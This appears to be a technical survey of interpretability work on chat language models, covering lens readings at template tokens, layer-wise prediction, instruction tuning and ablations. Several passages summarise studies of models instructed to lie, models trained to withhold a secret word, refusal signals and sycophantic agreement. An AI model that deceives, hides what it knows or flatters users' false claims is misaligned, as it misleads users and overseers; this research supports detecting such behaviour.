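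Other words in a prompt, including some before the template, also affect a later answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told a Claude model that someone might have implanted a thought in its internal states, and asked what it detected. When they began its response with a statement that it had found one, its most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" at a comma in the user's message.

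They then added the J-lens direction for another word, such as "lightning", at every token of that message, and the model reported the added word in most trials. This shows that the model can draw an answer from states in the user's message, not only from those at the template tokens. It doesn't prove that the original "elephant" at the comma caused the answer.

#### A secret word at the assistant header

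In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment that applied the logit lens to template tokens, though to look for a secret word rather than an answer. They trained Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints during training.

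They read layer 32 at the start-of-turn marker and at the word "model", the third and fourth of Gemma's five template tokens. They gave the lens's top 100 tokens to a smaller model, which had one guess at the secret. On a test set of 1,000 prompts and responses, in which users asked for hints, the smaller model guessed more accurately with the list than with the hints alone. A list from the same chat model without the extra training did not improve the guesses. Template tokens can therefore hold a readable word that the model withholds from its output.

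The secret is still a weak stand-in for an answer like "Canberra", because it is the same word in every conversation and training on a narrow task can leave traces of that task throughout a model. Cywiński and colleagues found that leaving unrelated conversations out of the training data, as they had in an earlier version of the study, made methods that read the model's states look unrealistically effective.

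In a second result, which is closer to the idea of rehearsal, the lens was of little help when users demanded the secret outright. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse such a demand without using the secret. If they are right, the word appears at the template tokens mainly when the coming response depends on it.

### Refusal and safety signals

There is stronger evidence that template tokens carry information about whether a model will refuse than about which particular answer it will give. Whether to refuse is a much simpler matter than, for example, which city to name, and researchers have measured refusals over many prompts.

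Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called features, and researchers try to work out what each one represents. Yeo and colleagues found seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama that influence refusal across seven kinds of harmful request. The features were most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. Without those tokens, the features' activation dropped sharply in both models.

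The refusal signal at the template tokens seems to depend on earlier words. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed features that represent specific kinds of harm, refusal-feature activity there fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed random features. They suggest that harmful words in the request trigger the refusal features, which then become active on the template tokens, possibly because developers fine-tune these models with the chat template in place.

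*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* links the state at the last token of the user's instruction to whether the request is harmful, and the state at the last template token to whether the model will refuse. In the lying run, the lens similarly showed a fact about Australia at the question mark and the kind of answer the assistant would give at the template tokens. One prompt is too little to establish that models handle factual questions this way, but the refusal results make it a reasonable hypothesis to test.

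Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found a safety signal at the assistant header in several model families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek. They inserted the header at various points in harmful and harmless responses, then trained linear probes on the hidden states at the header's tokens to distinguish the two kinds of response. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on conversations outside the training set.

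Probes on the last ordinary token of the same responses did consistently worse. The header's advantage therefore can't come merely from differences in style between the harmful and harmless texts, because those differences were available to both probes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal, and header tokens worked better than a generic token such as a line break.

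These headers came partway through a response, where the state can draw on text the model has already written. The results are less clear for the usual header, which comes directly after the user's message. Zhang and colleagues plotted the layer 15 states at "assistant" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two dimensions, and the harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. The plot reduces 4,096 numbers to two, so it may hide a boundary that a probe could find. The refusal features that Yeo and colleagues measured at the end of the prompt suggest that some safety signal is already present there.

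## How the predictions change from layer to layer

The candidate answers that Huan and colleagues saw at the template tokens appeared in the middle and late layers. The meaning of such a reading depends on its layer, because each layer's state is an unfinished stage of the same computation. Several studies have followed a single position from the first layer to the last. Lenses return common words or noise in the early layers, then candidate answers and intermediate results in the middle layers. Later, one answer becomes the top prediction and stays there until the last few layers switch to predicting the next token.

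*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) calls this process "Guess-then-Refine". The paper applies the tuned lens to four base models, GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, so its results describe predictions on ordinary text, without a chat template.

### Early layers

Gupta and colleagues gave the models passages from English Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and recorded the lens's top token at every layer. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these common tokens and almost all of the rarer ones.

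One explanation for why the first layers predict common words is that they have gathered little context, which makes a common word the best guess. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

It isn't clear that the model itself makes these guesses. When Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers instead. They attribute this to the logit lens's known failures in those layers, since most of the vocabulary is rare and a random readout will usually land on a rare token. They also retrained the tuned lens after cutting the influence of "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers.

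When a tuned lens can extract nothing from a state, it does best by returning the model's average output, which consists largely of common tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that this accounts for most of the lens's advantage in early layers. The safest conclusion is that early states contain little that a lens can use to identify the next token. A reader can't infer anything about the answer from "the" being the top prediction at position 14 in layer 3, or from the absence of "Canberra" there.

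### Candidates in the middle layers

Gupta and colleagues used tasks with a fixed set of options to study how a model arrives at an answer. These included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D, and labeling a sentence "positive" or "negative". In Pythia-6.9B, the valid options rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network. In the second half, different options ranked first at different layers.

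Some options tended to rank higher regardless of the question. "A" had an advantage in the middle layers on MMLU, and "positive" ranked ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. The leading option in a middle layer may therefore reflect a general bias and have little to do with the question.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed part of this account by patching. They took the state at the final position of a sentiment prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. This shows when the set of possible answers becomes fixed without relying on a lens, but the claim that the later layers then choose among the options still rests on the lens readings.

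The lens predicted the layer of this transition well in three of the models but not in Llama3-8B, the one most closely related to Huan and colleagues' main model. In Llama3-8B, words that were not among the options, such as "neutral", ranked near the top, so the lens showed only valid options at a later layer.

The layer at which an answer first appears also depends on how many tokens the answer has. On factual questions that the models answered correctly, a one-token answer first reached the top rank at about layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama3-8B. The first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25 in both. In Pythia-6.9B, the three tokens of an answer such as "New York City" first reached the top rank at about layers 27, 20 and 12. The model runs through all its layers again for each token, and "City" is easy to predict once the model has written "New York".

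When the models recalled a wrong fact, the first token of a multi-token answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer. A comparison of true and false answers would have to account for this. If "Sydney" appeared in an earlier layer than "Canberra", the cause could be how many tokens each name has or how easily the model recalls each name.

The correct token can also become the top prediction at one layer and lose that rank at a later one. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, applied the logit lens to GPT-2 as it answered questions about several documents. The correct token first ranked highest in the middle or later layers, and often lost that rank before regaining it and keeping it through the final layer. The gap between first reaching the top rank and keeping it was longest when the relevant document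 was in the middle of the prompt.

### Intermediate steps and answers

Some of the words in the middle layers are steps toward an answer and not candidates for it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The calculation has three steps:

$$4 + 17 = 21, \qquad 21 \times 2 = 42, \qquad 42 + 7 = 49$$

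The model answered 49 without writing 21 or 42. At the last token of the prompt, the J-lens showed none of the three numbers in roughly the first third of the network. All three then rose in rank together, perhaps because they are related, and their ranks separated at about layer 71 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The number 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

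The late appearance of 49 is weak evidence of order by itself, because 49 was also the next token and would have become the top prediction by the end anyway. The order of 21 and 42 is more informative because the model output neither. In patching experiments, the numbers also affected the calculation at the same depths where they appeared in the lens.

A larger test used 50 factual prompts that each required an unstated step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across all the prompts, such swaps made the expected new answer rank first in 70% of cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

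In Sonnet 4.5's successful trials, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. If swapping the animals had worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth. The model was therefore using "spider" before it had computed the number of legs.

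### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. They call the range from 0 to about 38 percent of its depth "sensory", the range from 38 to 92 percent the "workspace", and the rest "motor". They first compared how the J-lens arranges the vocabulary at each pair of layers, that is, which words have similar directions. The arrangement stayed much the same within each band and changed between bands. Four other measurements changed at about the same depths:

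| Measurement | 0–38% | 38–92% | 92–100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top J-lens words include the model's next token | Near zero for most of the band | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How strongly the readout favours a few words over the rest | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same word stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls back toward chance |
| Share of the state's dimensions that the lens's directions span | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

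The third row helps distinguish a topic from a prediction, because a concept the model is working with can stay top-ranked across several tokens, while the next token usually changes with each position.

All five measurements use the J-lens, so the first band could look quiet only because the lens fails there. Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not depend on the lens. They filled the blank in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the state at that position shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and flipped abruptly between them. The model's processing therefore does change at that depth, though the early layers may still contain concepts that the lens cannot read.

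The upper boundary is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice "somewhat post-hoc", and they sometimes saw the next token in the middle band too. They also read only 25 evenly spaced layers, which makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) used similar measurements to choose a middle band in five open instruct models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the band runs from layer 4 to layer 29 of 32. It ends 91% to 94% of the way up in all five models, close to the figure for Sonnet 4.5. Where it starts varies much more. It starts about 13% to 15% of the way up in four models and 43% of the way up in Llama-3.3-70B.

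Where the band starts also depends on the measurement. Gong and colleagues begin it at layer 8 of 64 in Qwen 3.6 27B. In the same model, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found no unspoken concepts below layer 20 on a prompt about the largest land animal.

### The switch to the next token

The switch near the top is easy to see when the next token is unrelated to the concept the model is working with. In the citrus test on Sonnet 4.5, when the model was partway through copying the word "crookedly", the middle layers gave "orange", "fruit", "thinking" and "imagine", and the last layers gave "edly", the rest of the word. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and then to the next token.

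*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, an independent check on Qwen 3.6 27B, counted a word as present at a given layer and position if its J-lens direction made up a large enough part of the state. On a prompt about sport, related words that the model never wrote filled 123 places in the middle band and none in the last eight layers, where words that appeared in the conversation still filled 116.

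The switch was far from complete on the animal prompt. In the middle band, unspoken words filled 42 places and spoken words filled 326. Near the top of the network, unspoken words filled 37 places and spoken words filled 112, so the unspoken words' share rose from 11% to 25%.

Huan and colleagues saw the same kind of last-layer switch in the Australia prompt, where predictions changed from "Canberra" to the end-of-turn marker and from false answers to "assistant". These switches also occurred in the truthful run, as the Claude and Qwen results would suggest.

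The switch can also happen without any drop in the candidate's score. Suppose that "Canberra" has a score of 14 after layer 31 and "assistant" has a score of 11. The softmax then makes "Canberra" about 20 times as likely, since $e^{14-11} \approx 20$. If layer 32 adds 6 to the score of "assistant" and nothing to that of "Canberra", the scores become 17 and 14 and the odds reverse. (This leaves out the normalisation step.) A chart of top tokens would show "Canberra" disappearing between the two layers, although its score had not changed. It would also hide any gradual rise in the score of "assistant" over earlier layers.

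Gupta and colleagues found that easy tokens reach the top rank in earlier layers. When the next word was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top at about layer 5, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The "assistant" that follows a start-of-header marker is among the easiest tokens to predict, yet Huan and colleagues found that it reached the top rank only in the last layer.

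The two studies used different lenses, which may be part of the explanation. A tuned lens is trained to return the model's final output, so it could show "assistant" as soon as the state identified the marker. The logit lens shows the word only when the state contains it in the form that the unembedding uses. Because the state identifies the marker from the start, a model can make that conversion in a single late layer and may gain nothing by making it sooner.

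The late timing also leaves the candidate available to the response, because no other position can read what layer 32 adds. The timing does not show whether the last template token uses the candidate.

### Changing the answer, its form or the output

One word can also replace another in a late layer because the model has settled on an answer but not yet on how to express it. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice questions, such as whether corn is yellow, grey, blue or pink. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, two models first favoured the usual labels A to D, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Olmo 7B Instruct switched abruptly to the correct labels at layer 29 of 32, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B did so at layer 23 of 28. Wiegreffe and colleagues don't report this pattern for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the third model they studied.

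Patching suggests that Olmo chooses an option before it chooses the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the same question twice, with the correct option in different places in the list, and copied the last token's state from one run into the other. When both runs used the labels A to D, the patched state determined the answer from about layer 24. When the runs used different labels but kept the correct option in the same place, the key layer was 29. One explanation they suggest is that layer 24 encodes the option's place in the list and layer 29 encodes the label for that place.

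The logit lens alone could have missed this. When the labels were 1 to 4, it never showed A to D as intermediate predictions, but patching still pointed to layer 29. Even with the ordinary labels, the logit lens didn't clearly show the choice at layer 24 until a few layers later.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the J-lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer, 大. Replacing the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the output to 长 ("long"), which showed that the model had used an English form of the answer to produce the Chinese one.

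A chart of top tokens can make three different events look alike:

| Late change | Example | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A different answer takes the lead | "positive" gives way to "negative" | The model would now give a different answer |
| The answer takes another form | "A" gives way to "Q", or "big" to 大 | The answer stays the same |
| A formatting token takes the lead | "Canberra" gives way to "assistant" | The position outputs no answer, and later positions can still read the candidate |

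Patching can distinguish the first two. If a state from an earlier layer already determines which option the model picks, regardless of which label the prompt gives that option, then a later change of label changes only the form of the answer. At template tokens before the last one, the prediction changes to a formatting token whatever the answer is, so this change is not evidence that the model has revised its answer.

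The change from "Canberra" to false answers in the lying run doesn't belong in this table because it happened between two positions, not between layers at the same position. A change from "Canberra" to "Melbourne" in the upper layers of the last template token would belong, and it would determine the first word of the response.

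## What instruction tuning changes

Comparisons of base models with their instruct versions give limited support to the idea that chat training makes a model form its answer at earlier tokens. Base models recall facts at the same positions as instruct models, and many can answer a short question just as promptly. Instruction tuning more clearly affects how decisively a model answers. In Claude models, it also seems to bring parts of the response into the states the model computes while reading the user's message.

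### Recall and confidence in base models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, traced where Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version recall facts. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and had each model label them true or false. They patched one state at a time from the true statement's run into the false statement's run and measured how far the label moved toward "TRUE". In both models, the states with the largest effects were at the city, the country and the last token. Across positions and layers, the two models' effects correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. These correlations may overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set effects in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them.

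The researchers also patched states from one model into the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the instruct model, but states from the instruct model often failed in the base model. They conclude that instruction tuning keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a base model to have information about its answer before it writes anything. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled many responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

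A model that has 70% confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right could reduce its pre-training error by slightly lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer. Making that adjustment from the first token onward requires an estimate of how likely the model is to end up giving that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that base models will be well calibrated when this estimate is easy to learn.

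Base models of up to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was worse in models instruction-tuned with reinforcement learning and in models that reasoned in writing before answering. This evidence is indirect because the experiments measured only outputs. Poor calibration also doesn't show that instruct models lack the estimate, since reinforcement learning doesn't reward accurate probabilities the way pre-training does.

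### The commitment step and concept mass

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compares what base and instruct models predict at the commitment step, the point at which the model writes the token that determines its answer. That token is the first in the response "Canberra" and the fourth in "The capital is Canberra".

The probability of a single token can understate how strongly a model favours an answer, because the same answer can begin in several ways. Yeom and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it:

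$$P_{\text{mass}}(t;c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid Q, y_{<t})$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is what the model has written before step $t$, and $S_c$ is the set of first tokens for the concept $c$. This set comes from the dataset's list of accepted answers, with variations in capitalization and leading spaces, and usually has 12 to 20 tokens.

In the paper's main example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", for a total of 0.490 (the paper gives 0.501). It gave 0.312 to "Mos", the start of "Moscow". Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the model wrote "Mos", even though the correct concept had a higher total probability.

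The sum can also overstate support for an answer. Many names begin with "C", so some of its 0.131 may belong to other answers.

When the model answers in a full sentence, the mass on the correct concept stays near zero until the commitment step. The measure covers only the next token, so the model may already have computed the answer by then. Yeom and colleagues' results for wrong answers in full sentences are hard to interpret because the main text reports an average mass of 0.77 on the correct concept at the commitment step, while the appendix describes almost none.

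### Answering at the first token

Yeom and colleagues report that instruct models answer short questions with the first token of the response, while base models given the same kind of prompt write filler first. Their table of first tokens covers only the Qwen3.5 family, at four sizes from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The base models in the table tended to open with a double line break, and the 4-billion-parameter base model gave it a probability of 96% to 99%.

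Other figures in the paper suggest that this doesn't hold for base models in general. Each model answered 3,000 short questions. The table below shows how many each model answered correctly and the share of those answers for which the correct concept already had a mass of at least 0.2 at the first response token.

| Model | Base: correct answers | Share with early mass | Instruct: correct answers | Share with early mass |
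|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 90 | 13% | 883 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 951 | 93% | 982 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | about 1,029 | 96% | 1,092 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | about 1,125 | 93% | 1,341 | 96% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model had the correct answer available at the first token almost as often as the instruct model did. Only the Qwen3.5 pair differed greatly, and its base model also scored very poorly. Instruction tuning therefore isn't necessary for a model to have an answer by the end of the prompt. These figures don't cover earlier positions.

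#### Signals before the first token

Yeom and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The probes used the state from which the model predicts its first token, which in a chat prompt is the state at the last template token. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes on instruct models scored 0.08 higher on average than probes on base models. When they used the model's probability for the correct option instead of a probe, the gap was 0.29. They conclude that instruction tuning brings information about correctness forward and has an even larger effect on how the model turns that information into output.

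The measure itself accounts for part of the larger gap. If a model answers with its first token, it will choose any option it gives more than half the probability, so that probability almost determines whether it is right. The instruct models scored between 0.974 and 0.999. If a base model is about to write a line break, the options' probabilities at that point are a much weaker guide to its eventual answer.

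The 0.08 is also uncertain. In the appendix's last-layer scores for the four Qwen3.5 pairs, the instruct models lead by only 0.025 on average, and at 9 billion parameters the base model is slightly ahead, by 0.844 to 0.835. The lead is larger in the middle layers, at 0.10 to 0.17, which is better evidence of a change inside the model because those layers are further from the choice between an answer and a line break. But errors that a base model makes because it misread the format may be harder to predict, and a probe for correctness doesn't show which answer the model has computed.

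### Wrong answers that start correctly

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the correct concept had a mass of at least 0.2 at the commitment step. These failures made up 16% to 47% of wrong answers in nine instruct models. The share rose with model size in both the Qwen and Llama families, and in Llama it went from 16% at 1 billion parameters to 47% at 70 billion.

This result doesn't establish that large models know the answer to almost half of the questions they get wrong, because in about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with a token that fits the correct answer and then wrote something else. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Lambert", the probability on "Adam" may have come from Lambert rather than Smith. Some of these responses may even have been right, because the scoring rejected any response that didn't contain a listed answer.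 In the two largest instruct models, about 80% of the responses that diverged after the first token still matched a listed answer at the second.

In the clearer cases, the model started with a token that doesn't fit the correct answer, such as "Mos". These cases made up only 3% to 10% of wrong answers.

Split probability, as in the Saint Basil's example, explains few of these cases in large instruct models. In 82% of the cases in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a single token had at least 95% of the correct concept's probability, but a wrong token was more likely. When Yeom and colleagues chose the most likely group of tokens instead of the most likely token, they corrected 6% to 7% of these errors in the two largest base models and about 2% in their instruct versions.

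Commitment failures also occur without instruction tuning. Their share was 42% in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 41% in the instruct version, and 40% and 47% respectively in Llama-3.1-70B. But instruction tuning made large models more decisive, including when they were wrong. When an instruct model started with a token that didn't fit, the average probability of that token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In base models, it stayed near 0.30.

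### Reading the input and producing the output

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, similarly conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes how models express information and has little effect on how they encode the input. They used yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and trained probes to predict the correct judgement from the model's states in the text being judged and at the output. Base and instruct models had similar probe scores at most layers in the text being judged, but instruct models scored much higher at the output.

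The result for the input is more informative than the result for the output. The probes at the output agreed most closely with the model's own answers in the earliest layers, which suggests that they could partly detect the "yes" or "no" the model had just written. If so, they would score higher on instruct models simply because those models give more correct answers. The study also doesn't examine the template tokens separately.

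*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located the attention heads that contribute most to a model's agreement with a user's false claim. The base and instruct models shared seven of their ten most important heads in early layers and nine of ten in late layers. The instruct model's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, so instruction tuning mostly strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

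Instruction tuning also makes models settle on each next token in later layers. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) used lenses to measure how far each layer's prediction was from the model's final one in six pairs of base and instruct models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The instruct models' predictions took more layers to get close to the final ones, even when Zhou compared tokens on which both models were equally confident. Using the chat template roughly doubled the difference. When Zhou replaced the MLPs in roughly the last 40% of an instruct model's layers with those of its base model, the delay shrank. Putting the instruct model's MLPs into the base model lengthened the delay there.

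This doesn't conflict with answering at an earlier token, because a model can start its answer sooner in the response and still take more layers to choose each token. The extra layers may help explain why middle layers in chat models show words other than the next token, but Zhou did not examine which words the layers predicted.

### The assistant's reactions before its turn

The strongest sign that post-training (instruction tuning and later training stages) leads a model to form part of its response earlier comes from the J-lens, which shows which words a model's internal state makes more likely, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the J-lens to a Claude model and its base model.

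In one prompt, the user said they had taken either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and added "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the post-trained model's readout included "safe" for the standard dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The base model's readout was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

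Gurnee and colleagues then ran three small sets of prompts and tracked words that would indicate the assistant's reaction. The base and post-trained models gave similar responses, and both ranked these words high while responding. Unlike the base model, the post-trained model usually ranked them high during the user's message too.

| Situation | Prompts | Words tracked |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentions a recent death while asking about something practical | 9 | "sorry", "loss", "grief", "sympathy" |
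| The user describes a hazard without noticing it | 10 | "danger", "unsafe", "warning", "toxic" |
| The user asks the model to think of an item and not reveal it yet | 7 | The item that the model later names |

The last set is closest to the question of candidate answers and suggests that a post-trained model may have chosen an item before it reaches any template token. But the test tracked only the chosen item. If the model tends to pick the most typical member of a category, that word could rank high just because the user has named the category. Comparing its rank with those of other typical members would help separate the two explanations.

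Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training frees the states in the user's message for this purpose, because the model no longer has to predict what the user will write. Waldis and colleagues found that instruction tuning barely changes how models encode input, but the two studies measured different things, so their results may not conflict. For example, a base model could represent the danger of an overdose in a form that a probe can read but that doesn't yet make the word "dangerous" more likely.

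Post-training also affects the template tokens. When the Claude model was playing a character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the word "Assistant", just before the response. They did not when it spoke as Claude, and they never ranked high in the base model on the same conversations.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found a more general effect in Gemma 2 2B. About 40% of the features they identified in the chat model's middle layer but not in the base model's were active mainly on template tokens.

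To test whether this mattered, they ran the chat model's upper layers on the base model's middle-layer states. The resulting predictions differed from the normal chat model's. Restoring the chat model's states at only the template tokens removed roughly half of that difference over the second to tenth tokens of the response. They left out the first token because restoring the last template token's state would have reproduced the normal chat model's prediction for it almost exactly.

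Instruction tuning therefore gives template tokens a larger role in the response. But the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues describe mostly concern the kind of response to give, such as whether to refuse, how long an answer the user wants, or whether the user has said something false. The researchers don't report features for particular answers such as "Canberra".

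## Whether the response depends on the template tokens

When Huan and colleagues disabled parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the template tokens, the model became worse at lying and often told the truth instead. Similar changes had little effect on truthful answers. A lying model's response therefore depends on something at these tokens. But the experiments removed whole modules or connections, so they can't show that the response depends on a candidate answer such as "Sydney".

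### Ablation, attention blocking and patching

Ablation, attention blocking and patching each change one part of a model's computation and let the remaining layers run as usual. Huan and colleagues used zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros. With the MLP at position $i$ in layer $l$ zeroed, the state becomes

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}$$

It keeps what earlier layers wrote and what attention adds, but loses the MLP's contribution.

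Attention blocking removes a single connection between two positions. In simplified form, the attention output is a weighted sum:

$$a_i^{(l)} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(l)}\, u_j^{(l)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $u_j$ is the information it takes from position $j$. Setting $\alpha_{15,11}$ to zero stops the word "assistant" at position 15 from reading "Australia" at position 11 in that layer. Position 17 can still read "Australia" directly.

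Patching replaces a state with one from another run. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, write it as

$$\tilde{h}_i^{(l)} = \begin{cases} h_i^{(l)}(S) & \text{if } i \in M \\ h_i^{(l)}(B) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $B$ is the prompt the model is processing, $S$ is the prompt that supplies the replacement, and $M$ is the set of positions to replace. Their prompts listed two facts, such as "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and asked for one of them. In the early layers of three Llama models, swapping the states at the name of the requested field usually changed the answer to the other fact. Past a certain layer it almost never did, which suggests that later positions had already read the name.

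In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, swaps at the last token of the prompt showed the reverse pattern, changing almost no answers before that layer and more after it. They still changed fewer answers than swaps at the field's name had, which is puzzling because in the top layer the last token's state alone determines the first token of the response. As a control, swapping states within the list of facts never changed an answer. This control is weaker than it looks because the list comes before the word that differs, so its states are identical in both runs.

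*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests whether a token's state is necessary and whether it is sufficient. It first zeroes that state and leaves the others alone, then zeroes the others and leaves that state alone. Huan and colleagues tested only whether parts of the template tokens were necessary.

### Disabling the template tokens in a lying model

In the main experiments, Huan and colleagues averaged results over 200 prompts that told the model to lie. They numbered the layers 0 to 31 and usually disabled five neighbouring layers at a time, so a result for layer 10 covers layers 8 to 12.

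| What they disabled | Where | Layers with the clearest effect on lying | Same test on truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | Positions 13–16 | 1–15, with the largest drop at 2 | Little effect |
| Attention to the subject ("Australia") | Positions 13–16 | Around 10 | Not reported |
| Attention to the words asking for a lie | Positions 13–16 | 11–12 | Not applicable |
| All attention output, one layer at a time | Position 17 | Around 13 | Not reported |

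They conclude that the template tokens combine the subject with the instruction to lie, and that the last position receives the result around layer 13.

#### The liar score

Another language model scored each response on how convincing a lie it was. In the main text, a convincing lie gets 9, a less convincing one 6, gibberish 3 and the truth 0. The appendix describes a scale from 1 to 10 with no category for gibberish, where 1 to 3 is the truth, so a 3 on that scale means the truth rather than gibberish.

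Averages are ambiguous too. An average of 3 on the main text's scale could mean that every response was gibberish, or that a third were convincing lies and the rest were true. Huan and colleagues checked responses by hand and report that scores were typically 0 or 9 where the effects were largest. For the MLP ablations, they separately confirmed that the model had switched to telling the truth.

#### Early MLPs

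The largest drop came from disabling the MLPs in layers 0 to 4, which fits poorly with the idea of a scratchpad. Information about the subject and the instruction to lie seems to reach the template tokens only around layers 10 to 12, too late for those MLPs to combine it. The MLPs may instead prepare the template tokens to receive it, for example by marking them as the start of the assistant's turn.

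In layer 13, position 17 can read only what is present at the earlier positions by the end of layer 12. The template tokens therefore have about three layers to combine the subject with the order to lie. A false answer that first appears at those tokens in a later layer comes too late for this read, though position 17 could read it afterward. The logit lens showed false answers in the middle and late layers, so some of them may not have contributed to what position 17 read around layer 13.

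Huan and colleagues also describe this experiment inconsistently. They write in the main text that they zeroed the MLP outputs, but in the appendix they write that they set $a_i^{(l)}$ to zero, which is the attention output in their equation. The appendix version is probably a slip, since they report a separate ablation of attention outputs. If the code did follow the appendix, the result would concern the information that attention brings to the template tokens, not what the MLPs compute at those tokens.

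#### Blocked connections

The attention results are better evidence that information passes through the template tokens. Blocking the template tokens from attending to either "Australia" or the instruction to lie disrupted lying, even though position 17 could still attend directly to both.

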